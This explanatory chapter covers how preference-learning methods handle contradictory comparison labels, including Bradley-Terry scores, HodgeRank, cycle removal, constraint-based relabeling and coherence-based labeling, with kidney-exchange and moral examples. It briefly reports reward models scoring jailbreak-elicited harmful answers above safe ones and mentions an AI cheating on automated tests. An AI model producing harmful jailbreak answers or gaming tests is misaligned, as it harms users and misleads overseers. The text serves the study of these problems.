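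Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose raters compared i and j nᵢⱼ times, and option i won wᵢ comparisons in total. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Its logarithm is

log L = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ log(e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Each win for i adds sᵢ to the first sum, and each comparison adds one term to the second sum regardless of who won. At the maximum, a tiny change in any score leaves log L the same, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For option i the derivative is wᵢ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼP(i,j), which gives the condition

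wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼP(i,j).

The left side is the number of comparisons that option i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. The fitted scores make the two equal for every option. Because log L is concave, it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck.

The condition also means that the scores depend only on how often raters compared each pair and how many comparisons each option won in total, not on which opponents it beat. Two sets of labels with the same pair counts and win totals therefore get the same scores, even if only one of them contains a cycle.

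### Why the model needs some contradiction

The condition has no solution if some option never loses. The model would have to give that option a 100% chance of winning each of its comparisons, which requires an infinite gap between scores.

More generally, the mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the labels determine finite scores when, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. If the first group won every comparison with the second, raising all its scores by the same amount would leave the probabilities within each group unchanged and make every result between the groups more probable. The likelihood would keep rising without reaching a maximum. If raters never compared the two groups, raising the scores would not change the likelihood, so the labels would not determine the distance between the groups. When each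 group has beaten the other at least once, moving them far apart makes some observed label almost impossible, which keeps the best scores finite.

Labels with no cycle and no reversal on a repeated pair always fail Ford's condition, because some ranking fits them all and the option at the top never loses. The model therefore needs contradictory labels to set the size of its scores. If raters choose A over B in 7 of 10 comparisons, the fitted gap is log(7/3), or 0.85. The gap is 2.2 for 9 out of 10, 4.6 for 99 out of 100, and infinite for 10 out of 10.

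Developers can add a penalty for large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the standard fit may have no minimum, and they add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. This keeps the scores finite, but when labels are consistent, the penalty determines the size of the gap between scores. If raters always choose A over B, a penalty weight of 0.01 in their formula gives a gap of about 3.9, while a weight of 0.001 gives about 5.8 for the same labels.

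### Scoring kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used Bradley-Terry scores for a moral decision. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors, and an algorithm chooses the trades. Often several sets of trades give the same number of transplants, and the researchers wanted to break these ties using the public's moral judgments.

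The researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient such a policy should take into account. The most common answers were age, health habits and general health. They gave each feature two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

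The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of her comparisons, and the old patient with a history of both heavy drinking and cancer won 6.4%. Freedman and colleagues report scores in the form e^(sᵢ), with the top patient set to 1. The second-ranked patient, who differed from the top patient only in having had cancer, scored 0.236, and the last scored 0.003. The top patient's chances of winning against each of the seven others, calculated from these scores, average 94%, which matches the share of comparisons she won, as the fitting condition requires.

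The gaps between scores reflect how strongly people agreed and don't measure how much more one patient matters than another. Freedman and colleagues note that their top patient has more than four times the score of the second, but this does not mean that saving her is more than four times as important. They therefore used the scores only to break ties, and never to choose one high-scoring patient over two others. They also ran the simulated exchange with evenly spaced weights that kept only the order of the patients, and the results barely changed.

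The order itself strongly affected which patients were matched. Over five simulated years, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores, but with them it matched the top patient type nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Most of this effect fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

The choice of patients made it easier for a single scale to fit. If everyone prefers to help younger people, lighter drinkers and people without a history of cancer, then in 19 of the 28 pairs one patient is preferred or tied on every feature, and only the other nine require a trade-off. The article gives the scores and overall win rates but not the results for each pair, which a reader would need to look for cycles.

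Freedman and colleagues list inconsistency in moral judgment, within and between people, as an unsolved problem for their method. Boerstler and colleagues later showed in experiments how much people's answers vary on the harder kidney choices. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used data from the same research group at Duke University to address differences between people.

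A more basic criticism is that Bradley-Terry does not distinguish ambivalence from indifference, since under the model an ambivalent person and an indifferent one would both choose each option about half the time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes people as having several priorities at once, such as saving as many lives as possible and saving their own family. A choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers puts these priorities in conflict, while a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag involves none of them. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which all the evidence reduces to one difference in scores and any indecision becomes random choice.

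They also argue that some priorities apply to a policy as a whole and not to single cases. Someone may think that young patients should usually come first but old patients should still get a fair share of kidneys. If she is asked about one pair at a time, she may pick the young patient in some cases and the old one in others. Her answers would look like noise around a weak preference for young patients, even though she is following a rule that no comparison of two patients can express.

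### Fitting the tax example

The ten raters who compared replies about a friend's tax fraud chose X over Y seven times, Y over Z seven times and Z over X six times. X therefore won 11 comparisons, Y won 10 and Z won 9. The scores whose expected totals match these are 0.13 for X, 0 for Y and −0.13 for Z. These scores give X a 53% chance of beating Y, Y a 53% chance of beating Z, and X a 57% chance of beating Z, but the raters chose Z over X 60% of the time. X ranks first because it beat Y by a wider margin than it lost to Z.

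A set of labels with no majority cycle could give the same scores, so a developer who keeps only the scores cannot tell whether the labels contained a cycle. If raters had split evenly on X and Y and on Y and Z, and had chosen X over Z six times out of ten, the totals would again be 11, 10 and 9. The model would fit those labels almost perfectly.

A standard test of fit uses the statistic 2 Σ O log(O/E), where O is the observed number of wins in each direction on each pair and E is the number the model predicts. The test has one degree of freedom, because the data contain three win rates and the model has two free score differences. For the tax example, the statistic is about 3.4, which gives a p-value near 0.06. Labels that did follow a single scale would fit at least this badly about 6% of the time, so the test does not reject the model at the usual 5% level. With twice as many labels in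 the same proportions, the statistic would be 6.9 and the p-value about 0.01, so the test would reject the model.

The p-value assumes that all 30 labels are independent, which is unlikely if ten people gave three labels each. If each person instead ranked the replies at random and labeled each pair to match that ranking, a cycle this strong would appear in only about one in 500 trials. Knowing who gave each label can therefore make the evidence against chance much stronger.

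Averaging spares the developer from deciding which labels are wrong, but the fit also depends on how often she has raters compare each pair. Suppose raters compared X and Z 20 times, again choosing Z 60% of the time, but still compared the other pairs 10 times each. X and Z would then have 15 wins each and Y would have 10, and all three fitted scores would be exactly 0. If raters compared X and Z 40 times at the same rate, Z would come first with a score of 0.09 and X would come last. Under the noise view, extra labels on a pair should only make the scores more precise, but when the labels contain a real cycle, extra labels can reverse the ranking even though every pair keeps the same win rate.

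### The part that no scores can reproduce

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method, often called HodgeRank, that separates a set of comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. Hodge theory is a branch of geometry, but for three options the method needs only arithmetic.

The first step is to write each result as a margin, the win rate minus one half. If scores could reproduce the margins exactly, each margin would be the difference between two scores, and the margins around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X would add up to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. In the tax example they add up to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl of the triangle. One third of the curl is the cyclic part of each margin, and the rest of the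 margin is the score part.

| Pair | Margin | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| Y over Z | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| Z over X | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 |
| Sum of squares | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.083 |

The score part corresponds to scores of 0.033 for X, 0 for Y and −0.033 for Z, which give nearly the same win rates as the Bradley-Terry fit. The score part and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total squared size, and the cyclic part makes up about 93% of it. The figure is 92% if we use log-odds, the scale that matches the Bradley-Terry model.

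Jiang and colleagues use the size of the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking, but a developer has to compare that size with what chance would produce. If raters flip a coin for every label, the cyclic part makes up a third of the total on average with three options and 80% with ten, because more options allow more ways for results to be cyclic. With three options and ten coin flips per pair, the cyclic part would have an average squared size of 0.025. In the tax example it is 0.083, or 3.3 times as large, and that ratio is almost equal to the fit statistic.

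When raters have not compared every pair, inconsistencies can also occur in longer loops without appearing in any triangle. Jiang and colleagues separate these from inconsistencies within triangles, which they call local. They illustrate the local kind with gourmets who cannot agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This suggests a more modest version of the noise view, in which a scale of harmfulness could reliably distinguish refusals from instructions for a crime even if the order among several refusals means little.

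Jiang and colleagues don't assume that the cyclic part is noise, because a divided group, or one person using several criteria, can produce cycles without any error.

If a cycle is equally strong on all three pairs, the score part is zero. Each option wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that either option in a pair is equally likely to win. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found that Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences.

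### Testing real data for a single scale

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons fits the Bradley-Terry model. According to the paper, the model's predictions and guarantees cannot be trusted if the data violate its assumptions.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* introduces a direct test of whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce. In one simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, the new test detected the cycles 82% of the time. The older Kendall–Smith count of cycles did so 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% rate of false alarms. The new test also rejected a single scale in all nine seasons of professional basketball the paper covered between 2015 and 2025. In one of those seasons, 12 of the 30 teams belonged to cycles.

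These data were the point margins of teams' wins, so the result is weak evidence of how often moral labels would fail to fit one scale. Changes in the teams' strength over time could also explain part of the result. If a team is stronger in spring than in autumn, its games against different opponents may not fit one score, even if a single scale ranks the teams on any given day.

The tests need far more labels per pair than most AI training sets contain. If the true win rates were the 70%, 70% and 60% of the tax example, raters would have to label each pair about 23 times for an 80% chance of rejecting the model. If all three rates were 60%, they would have to label each pair about 65 times. The tests also need comparisons that form a loop, which Anthropic's harmlessness data almost entirely lack.

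### What a score means when raters differ

Siththaranjan and colleagues ask what the fitted scores represent when raters don't share a scale. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't available to the model, such as the rater's identity, objective or mood. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others.

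This follows from the fitting condition, which makes each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. An option with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so it must have more expected wins, and therefore more observed wins. In the tax example, X has a Borda count of 55%, Y 50% and Z 45%. If the raters belong to the three camps of consistent raters, X's lead means only that X won more comparisons across the camps than the other replies, and doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers it.

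Their example is an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Its users compare answers with and without information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units per user, but four in five labels favor leaving the information out, and the model scores it 1.39 below the alternative. More labels would only make the developer more confident in this result.

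This case breaks the condition under which the fit recovers average values, because users differ much more about grant information than about other content. A comparison records which option a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average value, even with unlimited labels. The fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair.

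Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of possible values for each reply instead of a single score. One version gives each reply a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed values. A reply that some raters value highly and others reject should get a wide distribution.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A reward model trained on both kinds has no information about which objective a rater used. They took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

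| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed-values version, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed-values version, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model scores each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution of values, which penalises replies that do well on one objective and badly on the other. This roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences compared with the standard model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement came from using the 1st percentile, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used average values.

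Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in value their models could explain from the text alone. In the version with means and variances, the share was 89% for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined. A developer can take a drop like this as a sign that the labels mix different standards, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used.

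However, a reply's distribution could be wide because of careless answers, disagreement between raters or one rater's conflicting values, since the definition of hidden context also covers a rater's random errors. The width alone is not enough to tell which of these caused it. The version with means and variances also cannot reproduce a majority cycle, because it always gives the reply with the higher mean more than a 50% chance of winning.

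## The view that contradictions are mistakes to correct: removing cycles and applying constraints

Averaging reduces the effect of wrong labels but doesn't identify them. Some researchers instead treat a contradiction as proof that a rater made a mistake. They try to find and correct the mistake without changing the other labels.

Suppose a moral standard ranks the options, possibly with ties, and a label is correct if the chosen option is at least as good by that standard as the rejected one. If a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, all three labels can be correct only if the options are tied. Otherwise at least one label is wrong. This holds for every standard that ranks the options, so two people who disagree about honesty and loyalty can still agree that a rater whose answers form a cycle has made a mistake, unless the options are tied. The argument assumes that "morally better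 than" is transitive, which some philosophers dispute.

Correcting a few labels may also respect raters more than averaging does. Suppose a rater compares five replies in all ten pairs. Nine of her labels follow the order A, B, C, D, E, but she slips once and chooses E over B. A then has four wins, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each. The Bradley-Terry model uses only these totals, so it gives B and C equal scores, and D and E equal scores. The fit therefore loses her preferences for B over C and D over E, neither of which was a mistake. If the developer instead reverses the label E over B, the whole order returns and her other nine labels stay the same.

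The developer can also work out which label to reverse. The ten labels contain two cyclic triples (B, C, E and B, D, E), and E over B is the only label in both.

### Finding the fewest labels to change

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes removing cycles as a graph problem. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser, weighted by, for example, the winner's lead in votes. A cycle in the labels is a loop of arrows. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops, and the developer wants the one with the smallest total weight.

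Finding the feedback arc set with the least total weight is equivalent to finding the best ranking of the options. If the options are placed in any order from left to right, the arrows that point backwards form a feedback arc set, because the remaining arrows all point forwards and cannot form a cycle. The set with the least weight therefore comes from the order that overrules the least total weight of labels. This is called the Kemeny order, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 as a way to combine several people's rankings. The developer can then delete the backward arrows or reverse them.

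The rule can also be justified statistically. Suppose each label independently matches the true order with the same probability p, greater than one half. If an order overrules k of the N labels, the labels have probability p^(N−k)(1−p)^k under that order, which falls as k grows. The Kemeny order, which overrules the fewest labels, is therefore the most probable one if all orders were equally likely beforehand. The Bradley-Terry model instead assumes that raters err more often when two options are close in value.

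In the tax example, ten raters chose reply X over Y seven times, Y over Z seven times and Z over X six times. The three replies can be ranked in six possible orders, and each order contradicts some of the labels.

| Order | Overruled on X and Y | Overruled on Y and Z | Overruled on X and Z | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Y, Z, X | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Z, X, Y | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
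| X, Z, Y | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| Y, X, Z | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Z, Y, X | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |

Every possible order contradicts at least 12 of the 30 labels. The order X, Y, Z contradicts exactly 12, two fewer than the next best orders. If a single rater had chosen Z over X instead of X over Z, the top three orders would tie, each contradicting 13 labels. X, Y, Z matches 60% of the labels. If we therefore set p, the probability that a label matches the true order, to 0.6 and treat all six orders as equally likely beforehand, the probability that X, Y, Z is the true order is only about 42%.

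If the raters belong to the three consistent camps, the repair keeps every label from the four raters who hold the order X, Y, Z and overrules two of the three labels from each of the other six. The developer would then train on X over Z, although six of the ten raters chose Z over X. The proof shows that the 30 labels cannot all be correct by one standard, but the raters in this case were using three standards and none had contradicted herself, so there was no slip to correct.

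### When a cycle is too small to repair

A lone cycle gives almost no information about which label is wrong. Suppose a rater matches the true order 90% of the time on every pair, and her answers on one triple form a cycle. The cycle contains one mistake with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, or 1.1 mistakes on average. If the developer picks one of the three labels at random, it has only a 37% chance of being a mistake. Reversing it raises the expected number of mistakes from 1.1 to about 1.37. Deleting it doesn't change the expected accuracy of the remaining labels.

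Overlapping cycles are much more informative. For the rater who compared five replies, the same assumptions give a 78% chance that the label "E over B" is a mistake. To identify the mistaken label, a developer generally needs either cycles that share a label or some measure of how sure the raters were. Comparison sets in AI training often have few pairs per prompt, so they seldom contain overlapping cycles.

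The problem with large sets is the amount of computation. Five options have 120 possible orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Finding the minimum feedback arc set is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. A program can try every order for the handful of replies to one prompt, but a ranking of hundreds of acts needs an approximation.

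Hu and colleagues use a method that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993, which builds an order from both ends. Any option that loses to none of the remaining options takes the next place from the front, and any option that beats none of them takes the next place from the back. When neither kind is left, the option whose wins most exceed its losses takes the next place from the front, and the process repeats. In the tax example, X leads Y by four votes, Y leads Z by four, and Z leads X by two. Wins minus losses come to +2 for X, 0 for Y and −2 for Z, so X goes first. Y then loses to no remaining option, so it goes second, and the result is again X, Y, Z.

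### Cycle removal on AI judges

Hu and colleagues built a system called GED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise) to repair the judgments of AI models. They had GPT-4o compare ten replies to each problem in two tests, and its judgments contained a cycle for 64% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 38% of those in MATH, a mathematics test. Ten replies form 120 triples, so a few stray judgments are enough to create a cycle. Some of the cycles may also be among equally correct programs, in which case no judgment in the cycle is wrong.

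GED adds up the preference graphs of several AI judges, removes cycles with the approximation, then ranks each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of wins. In one experiment, Qwen2-72B, a language model, wrote ten answers to each question and the judges picked one. The table gives the average score of the chosen answers over five tests. Qwen2-72B scored 51.3 without selection.

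| Judges | Cycles kept | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three small models together | 54.9 | 56.1 |

Removing cycles helped in every row, by 0.9 to 2 points. Pooling the three small judges helped somewhat more, by 2.1 to 2.8 points over each judge alone. Both results support the view that contradictions are mistakes, at least for tests that consist mostly of questions with right answers.

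Hu and colleagues also prove that GED recovers the true order with high probability if each judge reverses each arrow independently with a probability below one half. The guarantee needs far more judges than they used. For ten replies and judges who err on 10% of pairs, their formula requires 94 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success, and it gives no guarantee with fewer than 57. GED may do better than the formula, but AI judges do not err independently. If several judges prefer an assertive tone, adding up their graphs strengthens that bias.

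*ContraSolver* (2024) handles cycles in a model's own preferences by first building a maximum spanning tree, which links all the answers through the strongest preferences available without closing a loop. It treats any preference that belongs to no cycle as definite, and sorts the others into those that cause contradictions and those that help to resolve them. In the experiment with ten answers per question, it averaged 54.1.

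GED's only test on anything like moral questions was indirect. The researchers trained two small models on replies that GED had selected, then had a reward model score their answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For Llama-2-7B, the harmlessness score rose from 69.67 to 69.71 after training, while the score on one of the helpfulness sets rose from 61.12 to 64.10. For Mistral-7B, harmlessness rose from 61.59 to 61.96. The training replies answered general requests from UltraFeedback, which may explain why harmlessness hardly changed. The experiment also didn't include a version of GED without cycle removal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles on harmlessness.

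### Flagging single labels

A statistical alternative keeps the scale of the Bradley-Terry view but gives every label its own possible error. Let y equal 1 for each label "i over j", and assume

y = sᵢ − sⱼ + e + small noise,

where e is the error of that one label. With no restriction on e, the errors could explain everything, so the method minimises

½ Σ (y − (sᵢ − sⱼ) − e)² + λ Σ |e|.

The λ term penalizes each error in proportion to its size. This penalty makes the errors sparse, meaning that e is exactly zero for most labels and nonzero only for those that fit the scores badly. The developer can then inspect, delete or reverse the labels with nonzero e.

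For the rater who compared five replies, fitting scores without error terms gives 0.8 for A, 0 for B and C, and −0.4 for D and E. The label E over B misses its predicted value by 1.4, and no other label misses by more than 1. With λ between 0.8 and 1.4, the method flags only E over B. At λ = 1, the scores become 0.80, 0.13, 0, −0.40 and −0.53, which restores the order A, B, C, D, E. With λ above 1.4, the method flags nothing, and with λ below 0.8, it starts to flag correct labels, so the result depends on the λ that the developer chooses.

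In a lone cycle, all three labels fit equally badly, so every way of dividing the correction among them is equally good. The method does worse on the tax example, where the six labels that chose Z over X fit the pooled scores least well. As λ falls, the method would flag those six, which are the majority's answer on that pair, before any other label.

### The consistency ratio

Decision analysts have repaired pairwise judgments since the 1970s, when the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process. An expert compares criteria in pairs and states how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale up to 9. The answers are perfectly consistent if they multiply correctly, so an expert who considers honesty three times as important as kindness, and kindness three times as important as loyalty, should consider honesty nine times as important as loyalty.

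Saaty measured the departure from this ideal with the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers, a number that equals the number of criteria n when the answers are perfectly consistent and exceeds it otherwise. The consistency index is

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1),

and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of randomly filled tables, which is 0.58 for three criteria. Saaty accepted a ratio of up to 0.1. For three criteria, λmax = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of the expert's direct ratio divided by the product of the other two.

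If the expert judges honesty five times as important as loyalty instead of nine, the ratio is 0.03 and the answers pass. If she judges it twice as important, the ratio is 0.22 and they fail, even though her order of the criteria is transitive. If she judges loyalty three times as important as honesty, her answers form a cycle and the ratio is 1.15. But a cycle in which each criterion is only 1.4 times as important as the next has a ratio just under 0.1, so it passes. The threshold limits the size of the inconsistency but doesn't guarantee that any ranking agrees with all the answers.

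Saaty advised analysts to have the expert reconsider her answers, but many later methods change the numbers automatically until the consistency ratio falls below 0.1. Critics object that the adjusted table departs from what the expert said. The expert with the strong cycle gave three ratios of 3. A program that shrinks all three equally must reduce them to 1.4, and the cycle still remains. If the program instead makes the answers perfectly consistent with the smallest proportional changes, all three criteria come out equally important, which removes every preference the expert stated.

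### Relabeling under constraints

Cycle removal enforces transitivity alone, but a developer can require more. Constraint-based relabeling treats each label as a statement that may be true or false, and adds rules about which statements can be true together. Four kinds of rule suit moral comparisons:

- Asymmetry: A over B and B over A cannot both be true, whichever reply the rater saw first.
- Transitivity: A over B, B over C and C over A cannot all be true.
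- Agreement with verdicts: if raters separately marked A safe and C unsafe, then A should beat C.
- Like treatment: if two replies differ only in an irrelevant detail, they should fare the same against any third reply.

Each label and each rule has a weight. A program searches for the combination of true and false values that maximizes the total weight of the labels kept and rules obeyed. Computer scientists call this weighted maximum satisfiability, or MAX-SAT. Like finding a feedback arc set, it is hard in general but easy for small sets.

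Suppose a user asks how to read his former partner's private messages. Reply A refuses, reply B describes in general terms how account recovery works, and reply C gives step-by-step instructions. Reply C* is the same as C except for the former partner's name. The raters' labels for the less harmful reply, with weights for how strongly they agreed, are:

1. A over B, weight 3
2. B over C, weight 1
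3. C over A, weight 2
4. A over C*, weight 2

Some raters may have forgotten whether to pick the more or the less harmful reply, which would explain label 3. Labels 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, and labels 3 and 4 give different results for C and C*. Separate verdicts mark A safe and C unsafe.

| Labels changed | Weight lost | Transitivity | Like treatment | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
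| 2 | 1 | Obeyed | Broken | Broken |
| 3 | 2 | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | Obeyed | Obeyed | Broken |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | Obeyed | Obeyed | Broken |

If transitivity is the only rule, the repair with the lowest penalty changes label 2, which ranks the step-by-step instructions as the least harmful reply. If the program must also follow the like-treatment rule, the repair with the lowest penalty changes label 3, which gives the sensible order A, B, C.

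The extra rules can also overwrite good labels. Treating like cases alike requires someone to decide which details are irrelevant. In the war study by Guzmán and colleagues, a developer who considered consent to the war irrelevant would erase a distinction that most participants thought mattered. Requiring comparisons to agree with verdicts on single acts can cause the same problem, since Landy and colleagues found that the same people can sincerely reverse their judgment when they compare two acts instead of rating each one.

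*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-hybrid, a system built on Delphi that applies this kind of repair to moral judgments of single situations rather than pairs. It splits a situation into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and generates paraphrases of the whole. Delphi judges each part and paraphrase as positive, neutral or negative. Further judgments come from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system links any two judgments that contradict each other, solves a MAX-SAT problem to decide which to keep, and takes a majority vote among those left.

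The system maximizes the total weight of the judgments it keeps plus one point for every contradiction resolved. Delphi's judgments of the original situation and its paraphrases each have a weight of 3, while judgments of parts and judgments from rules each have a weight of 1. If Delphi's original judgment contradicts four rules that agree with each other, keeping all five scores 7 and dropping the original judgment scores 8, so the system drops it. With three rules, the two choices tie at 6.

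The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of strongly charged situations that people had typed into Delphi's public demo, and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank, the collection of everyday judgments that Delphi had learned from. Jiang and colleagues chose the weights using development data. They measured accuracy against annotators' judgments, using the majority vote for the demo situations. The constraints therefore helped where Delphi made errors that few people would make, such as misjudging a genocide described as serving a good purpose, but made the system slightly less accurate on ordinary cases.

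A MAX-SAT program treats a genuine conflict between principles the same way it treats an error. Jiang and colleagues note that people may disagree about killing a bear to save a child because some put more weight on not killing and others on saving a life. The program may exclude one of these considerations as inconsistent, even though most people would regard both as valid. The researchers point out that a user who doesn't need a single verdict can take the whole graph as the output, which would keep the conflict visible.

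### Labels chosen for their coherence

If coherence is good evidence of correctness, a developer could do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for labels that are coherent according to a pretrained model, which has been trained to predict text but not on human feedback.

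The method gives each possible set of labels the score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies).

To measure mutual predictability, the researchers show the model all the labels except one and record the probability it assigns to the missing one. They repeat this for every label and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. For comparisons, the only consistency rule is asymmetry. The search starts from eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any inconsistency that results, and keeps a change if it raises the score. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, but it does so less often as it proceeds.

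Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a program's automated tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label the claims true or false, and asymmetry leaves four. One of these favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code, so neither suggests a single idea of harmlessness. The other two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. Consistency rules can't decide between these two, but the honest version scores higher because the pretrained model already associates harmlessness with honesty.

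A model trained with these labels agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0% of the time on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, versus 65.5% for a model trained on labels from one person per pair. Without the asymmetry rule, the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. Each request had only two replies, so no cycle among replies was possible and transitivity did not apply.

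The researchers also labeled 5,000 pairs by which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest, and used the labeled pairs to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, doing better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model that Anthropic had built on a related model, Claude 4 Opus, so they may reflect some of the same assumptions about harm as the assistant's replies.

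### How a coherent answer can be wrong

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They paired poems, counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. The method would have the same difficulty with a moral standard that a community holds but that is rare in the model's training text, and its labels could be coherent but follow the wrong standard.

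People's judgments can also be consistent but wrong. In another experiment in the same work, five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels contained no inconsistencies, but only 60% were correct on the test pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for these results. It defines coherence as the joint probability a model assigns to all its answers, and proves that optimising it works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. Optimising coherence then spreads the model's existing knowledge, but it does not protect against mistakes in the model's starting view. Wen and colleagues found that the method still worked fairly well on a test of truthfulness when all eight starting labels were wrong, because later steps corrected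 them. The same process would probably undo a few correct labels that contradicted the model's idea of harm.

Delphi shows how a system can be fairly coherent and still reflect the views of a narrow range of people. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested it with questionnaires adapted from psychology. Delphi accepted every statement that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and rejected every statement that harming someone can be acceptable for a greater good. It ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as young Americans and people on the political left tend to do. They concluded that, despite some inconsistencies, Delphi tended to mirror the morality of the groups its annotators came from. Further consistency rules would have removed the inconsistencies but not that bias.

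The same can happen in the example about private messages. If the raters had also made their mistake on the fourth pair and chosen C* over A, the labels would satisfy like treatment, and the lowest-weight way to remove the cycle would again be to change label 2. The repaired labels would obey asymmetry, transitivity and like treatment but rank the step-by-step instructions as the least harmful reply. Only the separate safe and unsafe verdicts could prevent this wrong repair, and they would need a total weight of more than 3, because labels 3 and 4 have a combined weight of 4 and label 2 has a weight of 1.

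### Checking against human judgments

The best protection is therefore evidence from outside the set of labels. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to write the principles an AI system should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests this idea at large scale. Its curation compares each label with the predictions of reward models trained on data that people had checked or guided, and doesn't look for cycles.

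The team started with about a million pairs. Human annotators verified some of them, using search engines and AI assistants where needed but making the final decisions themselves. Language models labeled the rest after seeing similar human-verified pairs. The team then trained two reward models, one on only the human-verified pairs and the other on the pairs labeled by language models. The team used these reward models and a group of language models to judge which labels were reliable for tens of millions of further pairs, with no more human checking. The team kept 26 million of the collection's 40 million pairs.

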